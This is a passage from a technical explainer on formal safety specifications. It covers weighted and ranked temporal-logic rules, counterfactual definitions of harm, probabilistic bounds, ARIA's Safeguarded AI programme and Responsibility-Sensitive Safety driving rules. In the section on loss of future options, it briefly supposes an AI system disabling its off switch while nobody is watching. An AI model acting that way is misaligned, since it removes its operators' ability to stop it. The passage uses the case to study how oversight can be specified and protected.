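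The links can change over time, but the set of agents is fixed, so a pedestrian who steps into view halfway through has to be on the list from the start. One workaround is to reserve spare places on the list and add a signal for whether each is occupied, so that the rule becomes "for all places, if occupied, then at least 2 metres away". For a fixed set, "for all" is only shorthand for a long "and", so the extension mainly adds a compact way to count over changing links. It can't express averages unless the total is known in advance, which is awkward for a rule such as "at most 1 per cent of users lose money". STL-GO also returns only true or false, so a designer who uses it loses the robustness number. The obstacle for crowds is mostly the logic, because cameras and radar can already measure where people are.

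### When rules conflict

A car that scrapes a parked van and a car that hits a person may both score −0.1, if each predicate measures clearance in metres and each simulated overlap is 10 centimetres. The minimum rule treats the two as equally bad. This matters most when every option breaks some rule. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives the example of a car that must reach a destination within 7 time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road. It can get there only by driving through the blockage or leaving its lane. Under a version of robustness that averages over time, each route scores −0.25 on the rule it breaks, so the two routes tie if the rules count equally.

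Their weighted STL gives each part of a formula a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. For parts joined by "and", the method multiplies a negative score by the part's own weight and a positive score by the combined weight of the other parts, then takes the minimum as usual. An important rule therefore gets a larger penalty when the car breaks it and a smaller margin when the car keeps it, so it is more likely to determine the result. If avoiding people has weight 0.999 and avoiding vans 0.001, the collision with the person scores −0.0999 and the scrape −0.0001. The weights never change a score's sign, so they don't change whether the whole formula is satisfied.

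A system can also learn the weights from people's comparisons, rankings or demonstrations of trajectories. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) takes this approach and tests it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data. Because weights can't change the sign, no set of preferences can make a trajectory that breaks the formula score higher than one that satisfies it. This protects against users who like dangerous driving. It doesn't help on the blocked road, where every way of reaching the destination breaks the formula and the learned weights alone determine which breach is preferable.

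A weight is still an exchange rate. With the importances above, overlapping a person by a twentieth of a millimetre scores better than overlapping a van by 10 centimetres. Designers who find any such trade unacceptable can rank the rules instead. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, compare trajectories on the most important rule first and look at the next rule only to break a tie. The cost of a rule is its shortfall, so a trajectory gains nothing by exceeding a requirement. In their example a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in lane. From best to worst, five possible trajectories have these costs:

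| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The top two trajectories would have the same ordinary robustness on the lane rule, because both stray equally far from the lane at their worst moment. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the breach lasts.

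Strict ranking is also very sensitive to small differences. If the costs on two rules are (3.005, 100) for one trajectory and (3.006, 2) for another, the first ranks higher because its cost on the first rule is 0.001 lower, even though it is far worse on the second. The table uses whole numbers to avoid this. The planner sorts each shortfall into one of a few bands and treats everything within a band as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour could fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 would fall into a higher one. But the example puts every collision in a single band, so a scratch and a death again rank equally. To separate them, the designer must define more bands or write separate rules for people and objects, which requires a predicate for severity.

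Ranking also makes planning harder. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that a hierarchy of N levels can require solving 2^N optimisation problems, or 1,024 for ten levels. It reduces this to two problems by building a single reward that preserves the ranking. Halder and colleagues instead combine the bands into one number, with the most important rule as the leading digit, so that 011 beats 140. Driving rulebooks also let designers leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

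These extensions largely solve the problem of stating priorities. People still have to choose the weights or ranks, and when the harms fall on different people, that choice is a moral decision.

### Duties after a breach, and exceptions

Some duties arise only after someone has broken another rule. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, must place an order next. Philosophers call the second duty contrary-to-duty, and law contains many such duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites the provision that, if a body appointed to assess AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment.

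Suppose the cabinet should hold at least 20 packs. In STL the two duties could be written as:

*always (stock ≥ 20) and always (if stock < 20, then eventually within 1 day (orders ≥ 1))*

If the stock falls to 15, the first half scores −5, so the whole formula can score at most −5. An agent that reorders at once gets the same verdict and score as one that does nothing. Dropping the first half is no better, because an agent that lets the cabinet run low every week and then reorders would count as fully compliant.

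*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that standard deontic logic, which has operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", also fails to express such duties. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and in an ideal world the cabinet is full and nobody needs to reorder. Such duties need a scale with at least three levels: the agent keeps the main duty, breaks it but makes amends, or breaks it and does nothing. Later deontic logics have these levels, and ranked STL rules can provide them if the designer scores the two halves of the formula separately. The three cases then have violation scores of (0, 0), (5, 0) and (5, 1), which puts them in the right order.

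Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic can represent norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that LTL may be unsuitable, using a paradox that combines obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox refutes only one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". They seem right about obligations, since a formula can describe which trajectories comply without containing the word "ought". Permission is harder to express because a trajectory in which a nurse never opens the cabinet doesn't show whether the nurse was allowed to open it.

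Deontic logics can also handle time. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes versions in which a duty has a deadline and persists until someone discharges it. Switching to a deontic logic means losing the numerical robustness score, because deontic verdicts are usually just "permitted", "forbidden" or "obligatory". *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes attaching a degree of compliance to each norm, which would restore something like robustness.

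Exceptions are a milder problem. "Stay in lane unless the lane is blocked" is easy to write as "always (if not blocked, then in lane)". But the exception has further exceptions, such as oncoming traffic or a cyclist alongside, and each one makes the condition longer. Halder and colleagues consider listing all the combinations cumbersome and often intractable. Defeasible deontic logics keep the rules separate and specify which one takes priority in a conflict. In both cases the obstacle is the logic, since stock levels and blocked lanes are easy to measure.

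### Harm after the trajectory ends

A formula with time limits depends only on a limited stretch of the future. For example, a formula might require that at every moment during one minute of driving, a car recovers within 3 seconds and then stays in its lane for 10 seconds. Checking this formula takes a 73-second trajectory.

Harm just past the end goes unnoticed. Suppose a 10-second prediction ends with a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a person standing in the road. The car satisfies "always[0,10] (d ≥ 2)" with a margin of 28 metres. But if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, and it will hit the person unless someone swerves or jumps. A better predicate subtracts the stopping distance, v²/10, from the gap:

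*always[0,10] (d − v²/10 ≥ 2)*

The car must always be able to stop at least 2 metres short. At the end of the prediction the left side is −10, so the car fails by 12 metres. The new predicate can measure the loss of an option, the ability to stop, because the physics of braking is simple.

The difficulty with delayed harm is usually prediction. "No tumour within 30 years" is easy to write in STL, but nobody can predict a person's health in such detail for that long. Regulators instead limit what they can measure now, such as the concentration of asbestos fibres in the air. A formula that limits exposure protects people only as well as exposure predicts later disease.

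Irreversible harm is also difficult to describe, because damage is permanent only if no possible future repairs it, and a trajectory contains only one future. If a lake is still dead when a 10-year simulation ends, it may recover in year 12 or never. A formula can require recovery within 10 years, but it is violated in both cases. If scientists know a point of no return, such as a minimum breeding population, the designer can use it as an ordinary threshold.

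The loss of future options raises the same problem. Suppose an AI system disables its off switch during a week in which nobody tries to use it. If the state doesn't record whether the switch works, the trajectory may be identical to one in which it did. Adding a signal for "switch connected" solves this case, but covers only the options someone thought to list. A general rule would be "at every moment, the operators have some way to stop the system", which refers to actions they didn't take. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic, from which PCTL derives, have an operator for "in some possible future". Checking a formula that uses this operator requires a world model that can produce alternative futures from each state. Claims that the AI caused a harm, judged against what else it could have done, require the same kind of model.

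## Can the logic say that an AI caused harm, or how likely harm is?

Suppose a driver-assistance system takes over the steering when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car passes 1.6 metres from the pedestrian. The rule "always (d ≥ 2)" scores this trajectory at −0.4. If the driver was attentive, the car would have passed at 2.5 metres without the assistant, for a score of +0.5. If the driver was looking at a phone, it would have passed at 1.1 metres, for a score of −0.9. The assistant endangered the pedestrian in the first case and reduced the danger in the second.

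Signal temporal logic (STL) gives the assistant a robustness of −0.4 both times because a monitor calculates robustness only from the trajectory it receives, and the recordings of distance and speed are identical. No other formula about these signals can distinguish the recordings either. Adding a signal for the driver's gaze would distinguish them, but the monitor would still need information about what this driver would have done next, which no recording contains.

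### Comparing two trajectories

A hyperproperty is a requirement that compares several trajectories, and HyperSTL extends STL to express them. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) gives a syntax in which a formula begins with phrases such as "for every trajectory π" or "there is a trajectory π", and its predicates can refer to more than one trajectory. The rest of the syntax is ordinary STL.

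Let π be the trajectory with the assistant on and π′ the one with it off. The formula "π breaks the rule and π′ keeps it" describes a violation that the assistant caused. With the attentive driver, the usual rules for "not" and "and" give min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4, so the formula is true. With the distracted driver, the value is min(0.4, −0.9) = −0.9, so the formula is false.

The formula doesn't detect harm when an assistant makes a bad situation worse. If the driver alone would have scored −0.4 and the assistant scores −0.9, the result is min(0.9, −0.4) = −0.4, which counts as no harm. Subtracting one score from the other would detect the harm, but STL combines scores only through minimums, maximums and sign changes, so a separate program has to do the subtraction.

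It is much harder to prove such a formula for a whole system than to test it on pairs of simulated trajectories, which is straightforward. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that building a program to prove HyperSTL formulas is very difficult, especially for systems modelled in proprietary software, and studies a similar extension of metric temporal logic (MTL) that existing tools can handle more easily.

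Deciding which trajectories to compare is also hard. "For every π and π′" includes pairs in which the assistant drives on an icy night in one and the driver drives on a dry afternoon in the other. The formula must therefore require the same circumstances in both, including those nobody recorded, such as whether the pedestrian was about to step back.

### Harm compared with a default action

A structural causal model represents these circumstances explicitly, with equations that calculate each variable from its causes and from background conditions whose own causes are outside the model. To work out what would have happened otherwise, a program infers the background conditions from what did happen, changes the action, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

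Causal models also have a counterfactual operator. The formula "[X ← x] φ" means that φ would hold if someone set X to x. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), φ contains no temporal operators, but variables can carry time stamps. For a recording with a finite number of samples, "always (d ≥ 2)" can therefore be written as a formula that joins the condition d ≥ 2 at each sample with "and". So "[assistant ← off] always (d ≥ 2)" can express that the car would have kept its distance without the assistant.

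Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing an action with a chosen default action under the same background conditions:

*harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))*

The utility function U measures how well off the affected person is. The expected value is an average over the background conditions consistent with what happened. If U is robustness, the assistant's harm is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 with the attentive driver. With the distracted driver it is 0, because the default outcome is worse than the actual one.

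The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under both treatments, 20 per cent of patients die, but everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. If treatment 2's effect on a patient is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated, half of the people it kills would otherwise have lived. Compared with no treatment, the harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 10 per cent for treatment 2.

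Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, under mild conditions, the environment can change so that maximising the objective, even after retraining, leads to needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good on average. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same outcome frequencies but different people suffer the bad outcomes. A factual objective can't distinguish these environments, although the harm differs.

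The robustness of a single trajectory is a factual objective, so the theorem applies to it too. But the theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely, and it measures harm against a default that someone has to choose.

Taking harm into account can change a decision substantially with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose reduced harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent.

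### When something else would have done the damage

Judging harm by comparing an action with a default action gives a strange result when something else would have caused the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so by this comparison the drone did not harm them.

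Their own definition has two conditions. The person's utility must be below a default, the level that counts as normal or expected in the context. Taking this action rather than some available alternative must also have caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, one changes the action and may hold some other facts at their actual values. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, so one can hold this fixed and remove the bomb. The refugees then live, so the drone harmed them under this definition.

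In another of their examples, an automated car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence instead, which injures Bob. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he had been unhurt and 0 if the car had hit the vehicle. The same kind of test shows that steering into the fence harmed him. It wasn't "strict harm", because that also requires that the alternative would not have left him worse off, and hitting the vehicle would have. Bob objects that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the vehicle. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him, so the verdict depends on which options the modeller includes.

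Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by ignoring chosen causal paths. In the drone example, they could ignore the drone's effect on the rebels and count only the direct harm from the bomb. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because there is no principle for choosing the paths.

Two stories from Richens and colleagues suggest that some freedom in defining harm is unavoidable. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before a better thief would have stolen two. In the other, Alice shoots a captive Bob to spare him death by torture. The two stories have the same causal equations, but most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. No definition that uses only the equations and the ranking of outcomes can match both judgments.

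### The dispute over the baseline

A harm constraint needs a baseline. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using "no treatment" as the baseline in the disease example. Under that baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so someone who wanted only to minimise harm would prefer no treatment, where 50 per cent of patients die, to treatment 2, where 20 per cent die.

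Beckers and colleagues instead compare each treatment with all the alternatives and set the default utility to that of being cured. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20 per cent of patients who die after treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility rather than minimising harm alone. They multiply harm by a factor λ, which represents aversion to causing harm, and subtract the result from utility. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so their method would leave patients untreated only if λ were above 3. But they consider values as high as 100 for medicine, so the choice of λ matters.

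They also reply that doctors normally measure a drug's harms against a placebo, and would call treatment 1 less effective for some patients rather than harmful to them. In their view, a question about harm has to specify the default action. A doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require causes harm compared with following the guidelines, but a passer-by with no duty to treat the patient causes no harm by not treating them.

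Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample to the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. The definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire. They think this is wrong because the officer couldn't have saved the soldier.

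For constraining an AI, a single explicit default seems more practical because a checker then has to predict only one alternative. But "do nothing" is a poor default for an AI with continuing duties. If an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators switches itself off, its action matches the default and so counts as causing zero harm. A better default would be what a competent operator, or the control system that the AI replaced, would have done.

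### What the world model has to provide

| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to predict | One default action | Every available action |
| Value judgments | Utility of each outcome and a default action | Utility of each outcome and a default utility |
| Background conditions | The same for the actual and default actions | The same for all actions |
| Events to hold fixed | None, unless someone excludes a causal path | Any intermediate event, such as the rebels' attack |

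The definition in the right-hand column also takes more computation. Deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, though Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for it to be feasible. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even a model of drug doses has infinitely many possible actions.

A conventional simulator can supply matched trajectories because it has a record of its own random events. An engineer can run it with the assistant on, then again with the assistant off and the same random events. Reusing the same random seed may not be enough to match the events. If the assistant's action changes how many random numbers the program uses, a number that decided the pedestrian's next step in one run may decide a gust of wind in the other.

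A learned world model may provide only a sample of possible futures for each action. Sampling one future with the assistant on and another with it off doesn't show what would have happened to the same pedestrian in the same circumstances. Outcome frequencies alone can still limit the harm. Richens and colleagues give this upper bound for a simple choice between two outcomes:

*chance of harm ≤ min(chance of a good outcome under the default, chance of a bad outcome under the action)*

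For treatment 2 this is min(0.5, 0.2), or 20 per cent. The true figure could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on how many of the patients killed by the treatment would have died anyway.

### How likely is a violation?

Saying how likely a violation is requires a distribution over trajectories, such as the futures that a world model predicts. The basic requirement is that the chance of negative robustness is at most some limit p. If 3,000 independently simulated trajectories contain no violation, then the chance of one in the simulator is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. How well this bound applies outside the simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy.

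Average robustness does not measure how likely a violation is. If nine trajectories in ten score +1 and the tenth scores −0.5, the average is 0.85, even though the system breaks its rule 10 per cent of the time.

Some variants of STL put probabilities into the formula itself. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, 2019) proposes HyperPSTL, which adds probabilities to STL and can also compare trajectories. Its intended uses include fairness and sensitivity to errors in a model's parameters. Wang checks formulas with statistical model checking, which draws sample trajectories and tests whether the formula holds at a chosen level of confidence.

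A logic of this type can require the assistant to break the distance rule no more often than the driver would. But this requirement doesn't limit counterfactual harm, because the assistant could save some pedestrians and endanger an equal number of others without changing the overall rate of violations. Similarly, the two treatments have the same death rate but cause different amounts of harm.

### When the right model is unknown

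These probabilities all assume that the model is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers many candidate models (called theories) and aims to bound the probability of harm under the true one without knowing which it is. In that paper, harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, so a negative robustness value would count.

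Each theory starts with a prior probability, and data raise or lower it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1 per cent under the first, 2 per cent under the second and 60 per cent under the third. The weighted average is about 3.6 per cent, which is far too low if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.1, the third theory is dropped, because its 5 per cent is less than a tenth of the combined 100 per cent, and the bound is 2 per cent. With α = 0.04, it is kept, and the bound is 60 per cent.

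They prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true theory is among the candidates from the start and α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. If each of the three theories began with a probability of one third, the guaranteed probability would be just under 70 per cent for α = 0.1 and just under 88 per cent for α = 0.04.

The guarantee becomes more restrictive when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options, each with an unknown average reward, for up to 25 steps. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With high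 α, the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous options. Intermediate values did about as well as the simple weighted average.

The experiment also shows why a limit's time period matters. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93 per cent. A limit on the chance of violating "always no explosion" over the whole run would prevent this risk from building up.

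### What ARIA asks for

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which develops tools for the kind of guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The programme calls for a specification language that covers both causation and probability. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), defines specifications as predicates about "counterfactual probabilities" over trajectories. The thesis gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and all unknowns had resolved the same way.

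This is close to the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, with inaction as the default. Dalrymple also refers readers to *Quantifying Harm*, which rejects inaction as a baseline.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. Its example is a cap on the probability of harm, measured against what would happen if the AI did nothing. The cap could apply to the difference between the probabilities of harm with and without the AI's action, or to the probability that the AI makes someone worse off. Treatment 2 reduces the death rate by 30 percentage points compared with doing nothing, but 10 per cent of all patients die because of it when they would otherwise have lived. It would pass a 5 per cent limit on the first reading and fail on the second.

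The programme changed direction between the two versions. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to fund a dedicated team that would develop specialised AI systems to use its tools, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive without it. The programme put more effort into the tools and widened them to include software and hardware verification. Ammann adds that international agreement on the original scheme had become less likely, and says the first area of application is cybersecurity.

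Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall's specification defines which messages may pass, so it doesn't require comparing an action's outcome with the outcome of doing nothing. The programme's early demonstrations may therefore not test whether anyone can write a usable specification of harm, even if they show that AI can help prove software correct.

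### Is specifying harm as hard as specifying human values?

All the definitions of harm above assume a utility function, so they can be used to determine whether an AI made someone worse off only after someone has decided what "worse off" means. For an AI that can affect almost any part of life, this would require weighing injury against lost money, privacy, friendship and freedom, for people who disagree about how much each of these matters. Critics can fairly object that this is as hard as specifying human values. Even the concept of harm is disputed. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it.

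One reply is to specify harm only in narrow domains. Dalrymple suggests electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, and looks for problems that scientists already understand and can predict in principle. Engineers can agree on safe voltages even if they disagree about what makes a good life. This works while the AI's effects stay within the domain, but a grid controller that can also send emails could cause harm that voltage limits don't cover.

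Another reply is to write rules about the AI system instead of its victims, such as "never disable the off switch" or "never connect to an outside network". These rules require far less agreement about values, and the signals they depend on are often easy to record. They can block some routes to many kinds of harm, including the grid controller's emails. But an AI could still cause harm through actions the rules permit, such as giving bad advice to an operator who trusts it.

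Designers can also use a conservative proxy, a measurable condition that is stricter than needed to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest handling rules in ordinary language by keeping a probability distribution over possible interpretations instead of committing to one. They leave open how to build this distribution.

A proxy can remove the need for a causal model. An AI can't cause a violation that doesn't occur, so keeping the chance of any violation below 1 per cent also keeps the chance of an AI-caused violation below that level. However, the AI may have to do nothing when every option is bad. Under such a limit, the assistant could not take over from the distracted driver, and the car would pass the pedestrian at 1.1 metres instead of 1.6.

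## What happened when driving rules were written in these logics?

Driving is the most developed test of formal safety rules. Positions, speeds and accelerations describe much of what can go wrong, and researchers can check a formula against recordings of thousands of ordinary drivers to see how many satisfy it. Some of the rules come from the physics of avoiding a crash and others from traffic law.

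### A safe distance built from assumptions

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop other cars from steering into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim for a car that never causes one. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. Its five common-sense rules include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

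They wanted a rule because they thought testing couldn't show that a car was safe enough. People cause about one death per million hours of driving. By their estimate, showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They also didn't think a simulator would solve the problem, because one that correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving program may still not capture how a new program's odd manoeuvres confuse other drivers.

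The simplest case is one car following another along a single lane. In RSS's worst case, the front car is travelling at speed u and suddenly brakes at rate B. The rear car is travelling at speed v and may accelerate at rate a during its response time T. It then brakes at rate b, the weakest braking the model permits.

- During the response time, the rear car covers vT + ½aT², and its speed rises to v + aT.
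- Braking from that speed to a stop takes another (v + aT)²/(2b).
- The front car covers u²/(2B) before it stops.

The gap must make up the difference:

*minimum gap = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the response time is 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake and reaches 22 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the minimum gap is 36.3 metres.

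The protection therefore depends on the braking rates the designer assumes. If the designer assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the gap can be 20 metres too short. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it stops 5 metres sooner, and even a gap of 56.5 metres is too short in the worst case.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS calls the situation dangerous and prescribes a "proper response" rather than forbidding it, since another driver may have caused it by cutting in. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. The gap is safe just before each dangerous period, and the formula allows exactly enough room for the proper response, so the car either regains a safe gap or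 stops without hitting anything. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, with a method for carrying the proof over to executable code.

A car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. If all road users respond properly and stay within the assumptions, there are no accidents. But as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming harder braking makes this less likely but requires longer gaps. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would require a gap of 81.5 metres in the first example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers used in the assumptions.

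The assumption about braking affects how many cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,760 cars an hour with gaps of 36.3 metres and 1,180 with gaps of 56.5 metres. A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to assume good brakes, which allow the shorter gap.

### The response rule in STL

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated RSS's rules for distances ahead and to the side into signal temporal logic (STL). For a car following another, the formula is roughly:

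*always (if the gap is safe now and unsafe at the next sample, then from that sample on:*
*for the first T seconds, acceleration ≤ a, unless the gap becomes safe; and*
*after T seconds, acceleration ≤ −b, unless the gap becomes safe)*

Both parts also require the front car to brake no harder than B. "Unless" stands for the "release" operator, which requires the rear car to keep braking up to the moment the gap becomes safe. Unlike the standard "until", it doesn't require the gap to ever become safe.

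The researchers ran the full set of formulas on 29 recordings of real motorway traffic from CommonRoad, a public library of driving scenarios, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds. About 5.9 per cent of the monitored trajectories broke the rules, most often because a rear car didn't brake hard enough or a car accelerated sideways too quickly. The formulas applied only when a safe situation became dangerous, so they did not cover cars that were already too close when the recording began. Adding a formula for those cars raised the figure to 12.3 per cent.

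One recording shows how much can depend on the trigger. A car changed lanes and ended up about 20 metres ahead of another. The gap was too short almost throughout, and the formula took effect only because the gap twice became safe for an instant. Without those two instants, the original formula would have passed the recording. After the second instant, the rear car had half a second before it had to brake at 4 m/s². It never braked that hard, and its robustness was −7. The monitor traced this score to the braking predicate, which means the rear car was accelerating at 3 m/s² at its worst moment.

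Hekmatnejad and colleagues then took one busy recording and changed only the assumptions. These are the numbers of violations:

| Assumed limits (rear acceleration, rear braking, front braking, in m/s²) | Response time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75, 6, 5 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| 5.5, 4, 10 | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| 8.25, 2, 15 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

They changed the limits on sideways movement along with these. The recorded driving was identical in all nine cases, but the number of violations rose from 20 to 902. A violation count for RSS therefore means little without the parameters used to calculate it.

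The limit on the front car's braking causes another difficulty, because the rear car can fail when the front car brakes too hard. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses a later version, meant for sorting simulated tests, that keeps only the requirements on the car under test.

Arechiga (2019), in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote a set of STL contracts for the software that controls a car. Arechiga gives preliminary evidence that the contracts are no stricter than existing safety guidelines for human drivers. They are guaranteed to prevent all collisions only if every road user follows them, and people often break even the rules they have to learn for a driving test.

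### Turning traffic law into numbers

Traffic law is vague partly because courts must decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so it can apply much more exact rules. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised motorway rules from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then wrote it in metric temporal logic (MTL).

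Most of the legal interpretation went into the predicates. Each vague term needed a threshold, and the researchers chose these values for their tests:

| Legal idea | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least 3 vehicles ahead in the same lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the traffic to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking without reason | Braking harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead, or over 2 m/s² harder than a vehicle ahead at a safe distance |
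| Impeding the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed |
| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

On an open motorway with no speed limit, the formula uses a recommended speed of 132 kilometres per hour. A car travelling alone at 79 kilometres per hour therefore obeys the rule about traffic flow, and one at 77 breaks it. A court could consider why the driver was going slowly, but the reason affects the formula's result only if its predicates cover it.

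With temporal operators, the safe-distance rule can require a car to always keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, while allowing it 3 seconds to restore the gap if another vehicle cuts in.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic (LTL), which cannot express deadlines such as 3 seconds. Language models can also produce the formulas. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists one such system, TR2MTL, which translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic (MTL).

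Intersections are harder. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to traffic from the right, priority signs and left turns. The stop-sign rule looks into the past:

*always (if the car crosses the stop line, then at some earlier time it stood still in front of the line for 3 seconds)*

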